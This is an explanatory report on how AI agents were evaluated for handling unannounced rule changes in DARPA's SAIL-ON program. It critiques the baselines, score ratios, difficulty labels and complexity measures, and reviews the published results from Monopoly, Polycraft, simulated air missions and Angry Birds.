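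Evaluators can also inflate every agent's score through their choice of novelties. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* describes a filter that keeps changes with a large effect on a baseline agent. If evaluators kept mainly the changes that hurt this agent and then used it as the baseline for scoring, they would have selected for low baseline scores. Any agent that worked differently from the baseline would tend to get a high PTI without adapting. Using a different baseline agent for scoring would reduce this bias.

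In a game against other programs, the baseline agent's score also depends on its opponents. The Monopoly evaluators tested each agent against three baseline agents. A baseline agent facing three copies of itself would win about a quarter of its games, and a rule change would not alter that because it would affect all four players alike, so its score could not be used to detect that the game had become harder to play well. With that win rate, the highest possible NRP would be 4, compared with 1.25 in a domain where the baseline agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, so averaging NRP across the two domains would make little sense.

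Evaluators also choose whether the baseline agent may learn during the trial. Holder and colleagues describe a baseline that cannot adapt. *NovGrid* (2022), a test platform in which agents move around a simple grid, uses a reinforcement learning program that keeps learning by its usual method. Just after a change involving a door and its key, this program scored only 0.0531 above an agent that acted at random, though it later improved. An agent may beat a baseline that cannot learn through ordinary continued learning. Comparing it with a baseline that does learn would show whether its methods for handling novelty add anything.

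*NovGrid* also measures performance as the difference between an agent's score and a random agent's. This measure works with zero and negative scores, and it removes successes due to guesswork. But comparing these differences across games with different scoring systems means little.

None of these baselines shows how well an agent could have done after the change. A reference from DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program, which began in 2018 and studied systems that learn one task after another, could help. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) compares each system with a "single-task expert" trained on just one of the tasks, and reports that this was the most robust of its measures.

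SAIL-ON's evaluators could have trained such an expert on the changed task themselves, without revealing the change to the agent teams. They could then have calculated how much of the available improvement an agent achieved:

- Share of available improvement = (agent − baseline) / (expert − baseline), using scores after the change

If the baseline agent wins 40 percent of its games and the expert wins 80 percent, an agent that wins 60 percent has achieved half of the available improvement. If the expert wins only 65 percent, the same agent has achieved 80 percent of the available improvement. This measure becomes unstable when the expert wins only slightly more often than the baseline agent. Training an expert for every novelty would also be expensive.

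### Raw numbers and uncertainty

Evaluators can make up for many of these weaknesses by publishing the numbers behind the ratios. For each novelty, a reader needs:

- the average scores of the agent and the baseline agent before the change, in the first and last 10 percent of the changed run, and over the whole of it
- the lowest and highest possible scores, and the score of an agent that acts at random
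- the number of trials, and the number in which either agent scored zero
- the results of each trial, or at least the spread between trials

Anyone can use these to recalculate NRP or PTI under another definition. A graph of both agents' average scores at each changed instance would also show when any recovery occurred. DARPA originally proposed measuring how effectively an agent responded as a function of the number of changed examples it had seen, which this graph would show.

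Recovery time is harder to define as a single figure. Baker and colleagues tried counting how much experience a system needed to regain its earlier performance after a drop. They concluded that this had not worked, because some systems never recovered and random variation made it hard to tell when the others had. Evaluators who publish a recovery time should therefore set the target performance level in advance and report separately how many trials never reached it.

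The strength of the evidence from an average ratio depends on the spread between trials. One system in the lifelong learning program, built for the strategy game StarCraft II, had an average ratio of 1.42 for improvement on a new task after practice on another, with a spread of 0.11. With a different schedule of tasks, its average was 1.85 but the spread was 1.38, so the evidence for any improvement was much weaker.

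The number of trials matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent wins 60 percent of its games in the final stretch and the baseline agent wins 40 percent. With 50 trials and ten final games in each, the 20-point lead has a margin of error of about 6 points at the 95 percent confidence level. With ten trials, the margin is about 14 points. Runs in the 2021 Angry Birds competition had 40 levels, so the last 10 percent of a run was four levels. With ten trials of that length, the margin would be about 21 points.

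These margins assume that every game is independent, but games in the same trial are not, because an agent that misunderstands the new rule may keep losing until the trial ends. Evaluators should calculate uncertainty from differences between whole trials. One way is to repeatedly draw a random sample of trials from the results, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score for each sample, and report the range that contains 95 percent of those scores. If the agent and the baseline played the same trials with the same random seeds, evaluators should draw their results in pairs, so that lucky dice rolls count for both.

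## What the SAIL-ON evaluations found

DARPA held three major evaluations of the ten teams' agents, but only a fraction of the scores are public. The most detailed public scores come from Monopoly, a Minecraft-like game called Polycraft, and simulated military missions. In some of these tests, a separate team designed the unannounced changes and ran the agent. In others, the agent's developers helped choose the changes, so those results deserve less weight.

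### Monopoly in 2021

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published the evaluators' scores for their agent. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three baseline agents, with one change introduced partway through. The changes involved new classes of object or action, attributes such as rents, or representations such as the position of properties. The detection rates in the table are CDT scores.

| Novelty type | Difficulty label | Detected by agent | Detected by best competitor | Games won by agent | Games won by best competitor |
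|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 76% | 64% |
| Class | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
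| Representation | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent matched or beat the best competitor's detection rate in every row and won more games in all but one. On hard class novelties, its win rate was 48 points lower than in the normal game, while the competitor's was only 20 points lower. The team could not explain this because the evaluators had not told it what the changes were. One possible reason is that the agent judged positions with a formula based on property values, expected rents and the benefit of completing a color set. The agent could put new rents or set sizes into the formula, but the formula had no term for an action that does not exist in ordinary Monopoly.

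The difficulty labels predicted win rates poorly. With two agents and three types of novelty, there were six cases in which the win rate should have fallen from easy to medium to hard. It did so in only one, the agent's results on class novelties. On representation novelties, the agent won more often as the labeled difficulty rose, and its win rates on the medium and hard sets were higher than its normal win rate. The labels still had some value, since the hard set produced the lowest win rate in four of the six cases.

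Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The paper does not give the number of trials, but the detection rates are consistent with about 25 to 30. With 25 trials, a detection rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the agent's rates of 40, 47 and 48 percent on class novelties are statistically indistinguishable. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, the evaluators always reported standard errors and statistical significance in their briefings to the program, but the published table omits them.

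The competitor columns also need some caution because the "best competitor" may not be the same team's agent in every row. The table gives the best competitor's win rate as exactly 58.448 percent for both easy class and easy representation novelties, which may be a copying error.

### A later Monopoly evaluation

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes another external evaluation, of an agent that judges positions in a similar way but finds changes more systematically. The agent predicts the next state of the game from its own copy of the rules and treats any mismatch as a novelty. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, normally $50. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 left. If the player has $477 instead, the agent tries different fines until its prediction matches, and infers that the fine is now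 $23. It then uses the corrected rules to simulate a few moves ahead.

The evaluators hid the novelties from the agent team, and the team hid the agent's design from the evaluators. The evaluators used more than 60 novelties of three types and ran at least 600 trials of 100 games. They reported win rates as multiples of a fixed 65 percent baseline, and the table converts these multiples back into percentages.

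| Novelty type | Difficulty label | Detected | Games won before the change | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | 100% | 92% | 99% |
| Action | Medium | 100% | 84% | 88% |
| Action | Hard | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| Interaction | Easy | 100% | 81% | 85% |
| Interaction | Medium | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Interaction | Hard | 100% | 79% | 74% |
| Relation | Easy | 100% | 96% | 95% |
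| Relation | Medium | 100% | 86% | 79% |
| Relation | Hard | 80% | 98% | 94% |

The agent raised no false alarms. This is plausible because the Monopoly simulator reports exact sums of money and positions, so a failed prediction is strong evidence of a change. The agent missed a fifth of the hard relation novelties because some had no visible effect until a player did something specific. One took effect only when the agent owned the whole green color set, which is among the most expensive, and in some trials the agent never completed it.

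The win rates before the change should be about the same in every row, because everyone was still playing ordinary Monopoly. They range from 79 to 98 percent, and the paper does not explain why. Whatever caused this spread could also have affected the games after the change, so differences between rows are weak evidence of which novelties were harder. It is safer to compare the win rates before and after the change within each row. The agent's win rate fell by no more than 7 points for any set of novelties.

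A small loss could mean that the agent adapted quickly or that the changes hardly mattered. The external results cannot settle this, since they do not show how the baseline agent fared after each change. The agent's authors tried to settle it with their own test, in which they compared the full agent with a version that had no novelty handling:

| Novelty type | With novelty handling | Without novelty handling |
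|---|---|---|
| Action | 83% | 76% |
| Relation | 82% | 68% |
| Interaction | 90% | 73% |

Novelty handling added between 7 and 17 points. The authors ran this test themselves, so it shows that novelty handling helped on novelties they could study, but it is weaker evidence about hidden ones. They acknowledge that some changes, such as different prices for selling houses, can barely affect the game.

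Detection rates were much higher than in the 2021 evaluation, when the best agent detected between 32 and 90 percent of changes. Better methods probably account for some of the improvement, but the evaluators had also changed the types of novelty, and agent teams had seen some of the novelties from earlier rounds.

### The Polycraft agent

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) describes an agent for Polycraft. The agent has to collect wood, diamonds and other materials to make a pogo stick, while a rival competes for the same resources and traders offer exchanges. The evaluation covered 288 novelties in ten categories, with three trials for each. Each trial had 50 attempts at the task, and the novelty appeared after the first 5 to 20.

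The agent's designers knew 216 of the 288 novelties during development, so an average over the whole set would mostly measure how well the agent handled changes they had already seen. The 72 concealed novelties, which a separate team tested, are a better measure of how it handles unannounced changes. Goel and colleagues conclude that their agent could complete the task efficiently despite concealed novelties. The evaluators' comparison agent, a standard planning program with no novelty handling, scored within 15 percent of the designers' agent before the change and much worse afterward.

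The evaluation also included three trials with no change. These are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, but they show that at least one of the program's domains included such trials.

Goel and colleagues report separate results for the part of the agent that looked for novelty in images. They trained it to reconstruct small patches of normal scenes, so a patch it reconstructed badly probably contained something new. They set its threshold using novelties they knew about, then tested it on nine visual novelties that an outside team had designed and kept secret.

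| Novelties | Changed episodes flagged | Normal episodes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | 67% | 19% |
| Hidden from the designers | 85% | 30% |

The detector caught more of the hidden changes than of the known ones, so the hidden changes were probably easier to see. But it also raised far more false alarms than its designers had planned for. A trial had 15 normal episodes on average. If the detector has a 30 percent chance of a false alarm in each episode, its chance of getting through all 15 without a false alarm is less than 1 percent. Used alone, it would have failed nearly every trial under the program's definition of a correct detection. The full agent also had detectors that used the game's data instead of its images.

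The team ran its other component tests itself. One tested a detector for changes in other characters' behavior, using seven novelties that the evaluators had shared with the team. The detector made correct detections in 65 percent of trials and raised false alarms in 3 percent. It reliably detected a rival that began gathering different resources, but never detected one that had become willing to trade and otherwise behaved normally, because that change appeared only if the agent approached the rival.

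The team also tested a learning component on four novelties it had designed so that no other part of the agent could solve them. The agent completed the task in 0 to 5 percent of attempts without the component and 10 to 59 percent with it. Learning can therefore help the agent succeed in some situations where it would otherwise usually fail, but the test did not measure how often hidden novelties would create such situations.

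### The military missions

Chadwick and colleagues drew up a scoring table for their fighter-jet scenario to infer from each mission's result whether the agent detected and understood the novelty.

| Result | Score | Target destroyed | Friendly losses | Novelty recorded as detected and characterized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | No | At least one, or time ran out | No |
| Abort | 0.5 | No | None | Yes |
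| Win | 1 | Yes | None | Yes |

The table credits a robust agent with a detection when it wins without noticing anything. The table can also miss a real detection, for example when an agent correctly works out that the missiles now reach farther but loses a jet on its way home.

The scoring can also favor the wrong decision. One proposed novelty places a civilian town or an embassy near the target, where aborting may be the sensible response. Aborting scores 0.5, while bombing the target anyway scores 1, because the table counts only friendly losses. The table also has no entry for a mission that destroys the target but loses an aircraft.

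*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues) reports results for one agent, HYDRA, in missions of this kind. HYDRA had previously played Angry Birds, CartPole and a Minecraft task. It uses a model of the world to plan a mission and predict how it will end. If the outcome differs too much from the prediction, HYDRA tries small changes to the model, such as extending a missile's range by one map square, until it finds one that explains what happened. It uses the revised model in the next mission.

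The researchers ran campaigns of 20 missions and introduced a change at a random point. They reported several measures separately instead of using the three-level score. The table shows HYDRA's results in the more realistic of two simulators.

| Change | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed, before | Target destroyed, after | Aircraft survived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected site near the target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
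| Longer missile range | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| Tougher target | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

A baseline agent that could not revise its model never destroyed the target after any of these changes. HYDRA's 5 percent in the first row counts as a success, because the researchers wanted it to abort once it had learned about the protected site. Detection was easy here because HYDRA received a news report after the mission saying that it had hit the site.

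The second row shows the clearest failure, where HYDRA always detected the longer missile range but rarely destroyed the target afterward. If a win with losses counts as 0, HYDRA would average between 0.32 and 0.37 on the three-level score, below the 0.5 that an agent would get by turning back every time.

HYDRA judged each mission by how it ended, so it apparently raised false alarms when it failed through ordinary bad luck. Its false alarm rates, 22 and 17 percent, exactly match the rates at which it failed to destroy the target in missions before anything had changed. If the false alarm rates are shares of campaigns, "detected" also has a looser meaning here than in the program's other results, because an agent with false alarms in 22 percent of trials cannot have a CDT above 78 percent.

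HYDRA did much better in the other simulator, which had less randomness. It detected every type of change without false alarms and, excluding missions it was supposed to abort, destroyed the target 85 to 100 percent of the time. But aircraft survived only half the time after three of the six types of change, including the longer missile range.

These results are a demonstration, not a blind test. Four people co-wrote both the paper and the description of the military novelties. The researchers chose by hand which parts of its model HYDRA could revise. Their list, which included protected sites, missile ranges, the toughness of enemy forces and areas of bad weather, covered all four changes in the table. HYDRA was not told about a change in advance, but its designers had given it a set of possible explanations that included the right one.

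### Playing well without detecting the change

Holder and colleagues drew several lessons from the program. They present these lessons without figures, but the published results allow a partial check. The group included the DARPA program manager, the leader of an evaluation team and the leader of an agent team, so it had seen far more of the results than outsiders have.

The first lesson drawn from the evaluations is that an agent's performance after a change does not directly depend on how accurately it detects the change. The 2021 Monopoly results fit this well. Under hard representation novelties, one agent won 82 percent of its games while detecting only 32 percent of the novelties. Under hard class novelties, it detected 48 percent but won only 29 percent of its games. Across the nine sets of novelties, the correlation between its detection rate and its win rate was 0.17, where 0 means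 no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the best competitor, the correlation was 0.47. With only nine sets, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 0.

HYDRA's difficulty with longer missile ranges shows the same thing from the other side, since perfect detection was no help without a workable response.

Detection was still useful in some cases. HYDRA revises its model only after it detects something, and without that step it never destroyed the target after a change. The later Monopoly agent lost up to 17 points without its novelty handling. The results suggest that some changes call for no response and that others require an agent to do more than detect them.

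A proper test would compare an agent's scores under system detection with its scores under given detection, but neither of the Monopoly papers reports both, and the HYDRA paper doesn't either.

Holder and colleagues add that agents must divide their resources between finding a change and coping with it. The later Monopoly team ran into this problem. Its logic-based method of identifying changes worked very well in the team's own tests but could be very slow, so for the external evaluation the team replaced much of it with faster, ordinary code.

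### Whether describing the change helped

The second lesson is that the agents' ability to characterize novelties did not significantly improve their ability to adapt. In the simpler simulator, for example, the researchers sometimes sent enemy jets against HYDRA's aircraft. HYDRA lost aircraft, wrongly concluded that the ground missiles had a longer range, and planned a route farther from the missile site. The new route also happened to avoid the jets. HYDRA then destroyed the target in every mission, although it still lost aircraft in half of them.

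This worked because the right response was the same under both explanations. If the jets had been patrolling the new route, the mistake would have led to a much worse result.

The lesson is harder to reconcile with agents that adapt by working out what has changed. The Monopoly agent that finds the new jail fine must characterize the novelty to plan its next moves. Similarly, Coltrane, an agent for Monopoly and VizDoom, represents the rules of a domain as a computer program and searches for small edits to it that would explain what the agent observes. In *Coltrane*, Loyall and colleagues (2025) cite a formal external evaluation and their own demonstrations as evidence that the system characterizes novelties accurately. Loyall also helped write the lessons from SAIL-ON.

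The two positions are compatible if the lesson is mainly about the hierarchy's labels, such as "goal" or "event," which agents had to report in the final phase. Knowing that a change counts as an event helps an agent little, far less than knowing that the fine is $23. Holder and colleagues do not draw this distinction or compare agents with and without characterization, though tests using WSU's five levels of hints could have provided that comparison.

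### Interactive and perceptual domains

Holder and colleagues' third lesson is that interactive domains are fundamentally different from perceptual ones, where an agent cannot seek information by acting. This difference comes mostly from how the tests work, so it needs little support from scores. The results do show that the ability to act helps only if the agent takes the right action. The Monopoly agent missed changes that it could have exposed by completing the green set, and the Polycraft agent's behavior detector missed a rival that would trade if asked. An agent could not detect these changes just by watching. In such cases, a low detection rate may reflect too little exploration rather than a poor detector.

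By contrast, the image detector in Polycraft flagged too many normal scenes as novel, and it could not check these detections on its own. Goel and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the flagged part of an image to decide where to explore, which is possible because Polycraft is interactive.

None of these results measures how much the two kinds of domain differ. The detector's scores come from images inside a game and can't be compared with the Monopoly scores, because the changes, number of trials and definitions are all different.

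### Gaps in the public record

No neutral table of all ten agent teams' results appears to be public. Holder and colleagues come closest to an official account of the program, but they say a complete review of the results is beyond the scope of their article. The evaluators presented their results, with standard errors, in briefings to the program's participants. The government team also seems to have published no scores comparing different agents in the military missions.

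Most of the available scores come from papers by the agents' developers, even where someone else ran the test. Independent evaluation protects each score from manipulation, but the developers still decide which scores to publish and what to compare them with. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues wrote about an agent that came first on most measures, and to their credit, they included the one result where it lost. A team that came last would have had much less reason to publish. The published scores therefore probably make the typical SAIL-ON agent look better than it was.

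Because of these gaps, outsiders cannot tell which of the ten teams' approaches worked best. No two of the agents described here have published scores on the same set of novelties, apart from the unnamed competitor in the 2021 Monopoly table. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the agents improved between 2019 and 2023, because the novelties changed from round to round and no published results cover the same agent in all three evaluations.

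## Comparing the difficulty of novelties and domains

A score averaged over several domains is hard to interpret unless the novelties in those domains were about equally hard. Suppose agent A adapts to 80 percent of easy novelties and 30 percent of hard ones, while agent B adapts to 70 and 20 percent. A is better at both, but if four-fifths of A's novelties are hard and four-fifths of B's are easy, A averages 40 percent and B 60. In SAIL-ON, each agent faced several domains but not all of them, so its average depended partly on which ones it faced.

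Comparisons between domains have the same weakness. If agents recovered from 70 percent of the changes in Monopoly and 40 percent in Angry Birds, adapting might be harder in Angry Birds, or the team evaluating that domain might have chosen harsher changes.

### Four meanings of difficulty

"Difficulty" can refer to any of these:

- how hard a change is to notice
- how much it harms an agent that does not adapt
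- how hard it is to adapt to
- how complex the domain was before the change

The first three can disagree within a single game, as these hypothetical changes to Monopoly show.

| Change | Noticing it | Harm without adaptation | Adapting to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every color set gets a different color | Easy | None | Nothing to do |
| One die shows a six 20% of the time instead of 17% | Very hard | Small | Easy |
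| The bank ignores a player's first request to buy each turn | Easy | Severe | Easy |
| Opponents refuse to trade with whoever is ahead | Hard | Severe | Hard |

All four changes start from ordinary Monopoly, so the complexity of the original domain is the same in every row. An evaluator who ranked the changes by harm would put the bank's behavior near the top, even though an agent can adapt to it just by asking twice.

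*NovPhy* tested both people and programs on Angry Birds. One change to the game strengthened an invisible upward push on passing objects. In the simplest type of level, people detected this change less reliably than any other in the study, because they could not see it and only had to adjust their aim slightly. Those who missed it played about as well as those who noticed it.

### The easy, medium and hard labels

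SAIL-ON's participants added three difficulty levels, easy, medium and hard, to each type of novelty, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023). Both versions of the paper say that the levels refer to detecting a novelty as well as coping with it. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) mentions only coping. A change that is hard to notice but easy to handle could therefore be "hard" under the first description and "easy" under the second.

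In Monopoly, the evaluation team assigned the difficulty labels. Its private library listed novelties by *expected* difficulty, so the labels were predictions. The program's public papers do not appear to give any criteria for them, such as a minimum drop in the baseline agent's win rate. Without shared criteria, a "hard" change in Monopoly may not be as hard as a "hard" change in CartPole.

The difficulty labels were poor predictors of win rates in the 2021 Monopoly evaluation, and no better for detection. Across two agents and three types of novelty, the hard set had the lowest detection rate in only two of six cases, not counting one tie.

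### Why the type of novelty does not settle the matter

The novelty hierarchy classifies a change by what it alters, so a change's category is a poor guide to how much it will affect an agent. In chess, adding a column to the board and repainting the pieces are both object novelties. The extra column would break a program that stores the board as an eight-by-eight grid, while repainting the pieces would not affect a program that doesn't use color.

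The score for a novelty type may depend on the specific change chosen to represent it. *NovPhy* used one change for each of the eight types, and its agents did best on the object novelty. That novelty was a pig or block in a new color, which hardly affected how the agents needed to play. A heavier pig would have belonged to the same type but might have produced a very different score.

The same change can be harder in one task than in another. The study applied each change to five kinds of level. One learning agent passed 59 percent of the changed levels that required rolling an object into a pig, but only 11 percent of those that required several hits. People passed 88 and 87 percent, respectively.

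### A proposal for measuring domain complexity

Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity, which describes the space of possibilities in a domain, from difficulty, which is the challenge a specific novelty poses within that space. They hoped that measuring complexity would help predict difficulty.

One example is an underwater vehicle whose developers built its planning software in a simulator, where any change in the sensor readings meant that something important had changed. In the sea, noise produced many different readings for effectively the same situation. A vehicle that treats every changed reading as important can keep revising its plan until it freezes or drifts off course. The developers solved the problem by grouping similar readings together.

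The proposal divides a domain's complexity into six components:

| Part | Component | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (independent of the agent) | Environment | Everything present, including objects, other agents and rules |
| Intrinsic | Task solution | The possible paths to completing the task |
| Extrinsic (dependent on the agent) | Performance | How the agent is scored and how well it does |
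| Extrinsic | Goals | The possible goals and the ways to reach them |
| Extrinsic | Planning | The plans that could be generated |
| Extrinsic | Skills | The physical and mental abilities the agent needs |

One component can increase while another decreases. For example, adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but if the boulder blocks a wrong turn, the maze becomes easier to solve.

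Doctor and colleagues then propose three kinds of measurement.

**Dimensionality** is the size of the problem. For a game, they calculate two figures:

- State-space complexity = log₁₀(number of possible states)
- Game-tree complexity = log₁₀(b^d), where b is the number of options at each turn and d is the number of turns in an average game

**Sparsity** is how rare success is, or how thinly the useful information is spread. Its two measures are the share of possible action sequences that succeed and the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality.

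**Diversity** describes how varied the domain is. It is measured mainly by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N for N values, when all values are equally likely. Dividing entropy by this maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

### CartPole worked through

In the two-dimensional version of CartPole, the cart moves only left or right. Doctor and colleagues divide its position into 100 values, its speed into 10, the pole's angle into 100 and the pole's speed of rotation into 10. That gives a million (10⁶) possible states, so the state-space complexity is 6. The agent chooses between two actions at each of up to 100 steps, which gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sequences of actions, so the game-tree complexity is 30.

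In the three-dimensional version, the cart can also move forward and backward, the pole can tilt in any direction, and balls move around the space. The state-space complexity is 24 with one ball, and the game-tree complexity is 60 with four actions.

To estimate sparsity, the researchers first found how many pushes in the same direction would topple the pole (between nine and ten in two dimensions). They then used random sampling to estimate the share of action sequences that stayed within that limit. To measure diversity, they recorded 20,000 samples of random play and added up the entropy of the sensor readings.

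In a third version, they raised gravity in the two-dimensional game from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared, the kind of change an evaluation team might use as a novelty.

| Measure | Two dimensions | Two dimensions, high gravity | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space complexity | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Successful action sequences | 11.7% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Gini index of trained agents' scores | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
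| Entropy of sensor readings | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

The state-space complexity is the same under high gravity because the number of positions and speeds does not depend on gravity. The share of successful sequences barely changed, and the entropy fell, which would suggest a slightly simpler game. Yet in earlier experiments, high gravity had cut a learning agent's average performance by about half. The measures clearly distinguish the two games, but they give almost no indication of how much high gravity would reduce the agent's performance.

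Another measure in the same paper, from Pereyda and Holder, better reflects changes in gravity. It defines a task's complexity by the simplest agents that can reach each level of performance. The researchers trained neural networks under one gravity, tested them under another, and looked for the smallest number of layers that was enough. Networks needed more layers when gravity increased, and the effect was weaker when gravity decreased. However, this measure doesn't predict difficulty before agents try the task. An evaluator has to train and test many agents to obtain it, and the result applies only to agents of that kind.

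### Problems with the complexity measures

The two measures of dimensionality can rank domains in opposite orders. Doctor and colleagues don't give a game-tree size for Monopoly, but their estimates of 12 options per turn and 120 turns per game imply about 10^130.

| Domain | State-space complexity | Game-tree complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 3 | 5 |
| CartPole, two dimensions | 6 | 30 |
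| CartPole, three dimensions | 24 | 60 |
| Qubic (tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 × 4 grid) | 30 | 34 |
| Polycraft, making a pogo stick | 60 | 817 |
| Monopoly | Up to about 80 | About 130 |

Monopoly has more possible states than the Polycraft task, but Polycraft has a far larger game tree. Much of the difference comes from counting each small movement as a turn, which gives successful agents about 500 turns. The number of steps also affects CartPole's game-tree complexity. If the agent had 200 steps instead of 100, the complexity of the two-dimensional version would double to 60, the published figure for the three-dimensional version.

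Many important novelties would not affect these numbers. In Monopoly, the 12 options are the 11 possible totals of two dice plus being stuck in jail. A third die would raise the number of options to 17 and the game-tree complexity to about 148. Doubling every rent would change neither figure, though it could disrupt an agent's whole strategy.

The direction of the other measures is also inconsistent. In CartPole, the researchers treat higher entropy as greater diversity, but for two sets of images they say that diversity is greatest when normalized entropy is near 0.5. By this rule, a set of handwritten digits with an entropy of 0.09 and a set of color photographs with an entropy of 0.925 are both low in diversity. Success is sparser in the three-dimensional CartPole because fewer action sequences succeed, but its lower Gini index indicates less sparsity.

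For images, the dimensionality formula multiplies the numbers of pixels, color channels, classes, pixel values and images. Doubling the number of training images therefore makes a domain look more complex, even though extra examples usually make it easier to learn.

Doctor and colleagues present their work as an early attempt and list the connection between complexity and difficulty as an open question, asking whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average. As supporting evidence, they cite a 2014 study by Remus and Ziegelmayer, which found a strong correlation between the complexity of text collections and the performance of a standard classifier. But that result concerns differences between domains, and no comparable test has shown that the measures predict how agents respond to hidden changes.

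### Measuring the distance from the old world to the new

Another approach is to measure how much a change makes the world differ from its previous state. Doctor and colleagues mention a 2021 framework by Boult and others that defines novelty through measures of dissimilarity, both in the world and in what an agent observes. These measures can differ greatly. For example, if a Monopoly opponent becomes willing to sell its best property but nobody makes an offer, the world has changed but the agent's observations have not.

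For a simple change, an evaluator can use the distance between old and new observations to predict how long detection should take, before testing any agent. With one false alarm per 1,000 rolls, the theory of quickest change detection gives an average delay of about 24 rolls when a fair die starts showing a six half the time. If the die shows a six only 20 percent of the time, the delay rises to about 1,800 rolls, or 15 games of Monopoly at 120 rolls per game. Real agents would usually take longer than the theory predicts.

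The same calculation is impractical for Angry Birds, a problem its researchers addressed in a separate 2021 paper, *The difficulty of novelty detection in open-world physical domains*. Later results in *NovPhy* suggest that changes are generally easier to detect when they are visible before the player acts. Counting the level in which they made the report, people took an average of 1.12 to 1.19 levels to report each of the three changes they could see only through interaction, and 1.00 to 1.05 levels for each of the other five.

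A distance of this kind does not measure how much a novelty harms an agent's performance. Recoloring every block in Angry Birds changes many pixels but may not affect any of the agent's shots, while moving the slingshot to the other side of the screen changes only one position and can make the agent's usual shots useless.

### People and programs on the same novelties

*NovPhy* provides the most direct evidence that difficulty depends on the player. It pairs each of eight changes with each of five kinds of level, making 40 combinations. The levels are designed so that players cannot avoid the effects of the change.

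The human players were 47 unpaid volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced at Angry Birds. Each played ten trials, so about a dozen people attempted each combination. A trial had one to four normal levels and four changed ones. After each level, players said whether they had detected a novelty.

The researchers also tested 11 agents, including one that acted at random. Each agent played 40 trials of every combination, with up to 40 normal levels followed by 40 changed ones. Seven agents used learning or searched for new solutions, and the evaluators told them when the change occurred. The other four had to detect it themselves.

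The table compares people with three of the agents. "Fixed network" is a neural network that learned the normal task and did not learn during the trial. "Adaptive network" is the same kind of network with an added component for adapting to novelty. Datalab is a rule-based competition program. The pass rates cover the last two changed levels for people and the last 20 for agents.

| Type | Change | Detected by people | Passed by people | Passed by fixed network | Passed by adaptive network | Passed by Datalab |
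|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | New color of pig or block | 100% | 95% | 65% | 79% | 37% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 95% | 85% | 6% | 73% | 5% |
| Actions | An upward push grows stronger | 90% | 78% | 7% | 56% | 3% |
| Interactions | Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 95% | 69% | 10% | 75% | 10% |
| Relations | The slingshot moves to the right side | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
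| Environments | Gravity is reversed | 96% | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Goals | The upward push becomes downward | 92% | 78% | 7% | 45% | 8% |
| Events | A storm follows the first shot | 97% | 76% | 27% | 21% | 13% |

People found the moved slingshot the easiest novelty, but all 11 agents failed it completely. The researchers blame a tool they had supplied for calculating shots, which was designed for a slingshot on the left and downward gravity. The adaptive agents could learn to choose different targets, but they still relied on this tool to aim. When gravity was reversed, the random agent passed 3 percent of levels, more than any other agent.

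Magnetic blocks were the hardest change for people and the second easiest for the adaptive network. The researchers explain that people did worse on changes that required very accurate shots. The adaptive network's lead of six percentage points is small compared with the published margin of 16 points on its score. It also had 40 changed levels to practice on, while people had four, and people did better over the same number of levels.

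Across the eight changes, the rank correlation between people's pass rates and the adaptive network's is about −0.3. Eight changes are too few for this to be evidence of a true negative relationship, but the result does not support the idea that a change has one difficulty that applies to everyone.

People detected 96 percent of changes overall, far more than any agent, but this may be partly because they expected changes. The researchers could reset an agent after every trial, but a person who had played several trials knew that something was likely to change. The question after each level also reminded people of this.

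### Calibrating with a baseline, a panel or people

Since labels and formulas are unreliable, evaluators can measure difficulty by having someone attempt the changed task before the official test. They have three main options.

The easiest way to measure a novelty's difficulty is to run the baseline agent before and after the change and record how much its score drops. This measures the harm only to that agent and does not show whether the loss could be recovered. In the table above, the fixed network scored zero both with the moved slingshot and with reversed gravity, and those scores alone could not show that people would find both changes easy. The method also fails in games where the baseline plays against copies of itself.

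Testing a panel of several agents gives a range of difficulty estimates instead of one figure, but this helps only if the agents are different enough. The second adaptive agent in *NovPhy* used a different kind of network from the first but the same component for adapting, and it ranked the eight changes almost identically (a correlation of about 0.99). This agreement mostly reflects the design the two agents share, though an evaluator might mistake it for strong evidence about the changes. The whole panel of 11 agents would have rated the moved slingshot impossible.

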